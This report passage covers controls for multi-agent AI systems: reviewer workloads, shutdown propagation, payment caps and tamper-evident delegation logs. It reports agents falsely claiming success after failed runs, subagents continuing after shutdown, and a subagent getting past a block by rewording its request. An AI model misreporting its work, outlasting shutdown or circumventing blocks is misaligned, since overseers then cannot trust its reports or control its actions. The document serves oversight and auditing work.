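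False reports of success deserve attention because they can be common among failed runs. In the test by Kumar and colleagues, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but then reported the task as done. These agents worked in a fixed sequence of stages rather than a tree, so the rate for subagents may differ.

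Flagging every run in which the agent expresses doubt would produce many false alarms. Phrases suggesting trouble appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones. Checking whether the portal contains forty payments would be more reliable.

### What official guidance recommends

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves the choice of checks to each organization but offers options, including comparing the final output with the user's original task, using different models as judges, and checking authority again at every privileged action. It also recommends limiting how much each reviewer has to read. If the workload exceeds that limit, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

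The Gradient Institute also warns that if overseers supervise only the orchestrator, its subagents may keep running after they stop it. To prevent this, the institute recommends passing the shutdown signal down the tree and giving subagents time limits.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments. It prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in a prompt, and advises denying an action by default if its approver is unavailable.

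One of its case studies closely resembles the payment example. The company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these limits. A similar cap could stop an invoice error that pushed the total too high, but not a payment of the right amount to the wrong account. The case study gives no error rates.

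Both documents recommend checking whether human review works. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an agent's action. But a low rejection rate, like Claude Code's 93% approval rate, doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The Gradient Institute suggests slipping known errors into the approval queue, which is better because it measures how many errors reviewers catch.

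A company could also measure how much the blind spots of two automated checks overlap by running both on 100 known violations and counting how many both miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

### Tracing a payment back to the manager

If the system pays early despite these checks, an auditor needs to find out who authorized the payment and where the process failed. An article published by O'Reilly points out that ordinary logs may show that one service called another, but not that anyone authorized the delegation. Its author is developing a protocol to address this, so has an interest in the problem, but the gap is real. For the payment example, a useful delegation record would contain:

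1. the manager's request, including the approval rule, and any later approval, with its time and the batch it covers
2. the orchestrator's handoff to the banking subagent, with both agents' identifiers and the permissions passed on
3. the banking subagent's call to release the batch, linked to that handoff
4. the bank's response

The auditor can then follow the links from the payment back to the manager. A check at the tool boundary could use the same links before the payment and refuse a call that doesn't lead back to a valid approval.

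Omitting even one field can make a log useless for answering a particular question. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible results when an auditor checks a log against a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the manager approved the batch first, however many tool calls it contains.

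The record should also include blocked attempts and retries. Otherwise, a payment that succeeded on the first try looks the same as one the subagent got through by rewording a blocked request. The auditor also has to know that nobody changed the record afterwards. One solution is to store in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

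Much of this information is lost if the log records subagents' actions under the orchestrator's name, or if several agents share an account. The log then shows only that "the orchestrator" released the batch before approval, whether the orchestrator dropped the rule or the subagent ignored it. With separate identifiers and the text of the handoff, the auditor can tell whether the banking subagent received the rule. If it didn't, the company needs to fix how the orchestrator delegates. If it did, better handoffs won't solve the problem, and the company should probably take away the subagent's ability to release payments.

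Even separate records won't always identify one agent at fault. If two subagents understand "approved" differently, both can follow their instructions and the system can make a payment without the manager's consent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends deciding in advance which people are accountable for the system, instead of relying on an investigation to find a single culprit.
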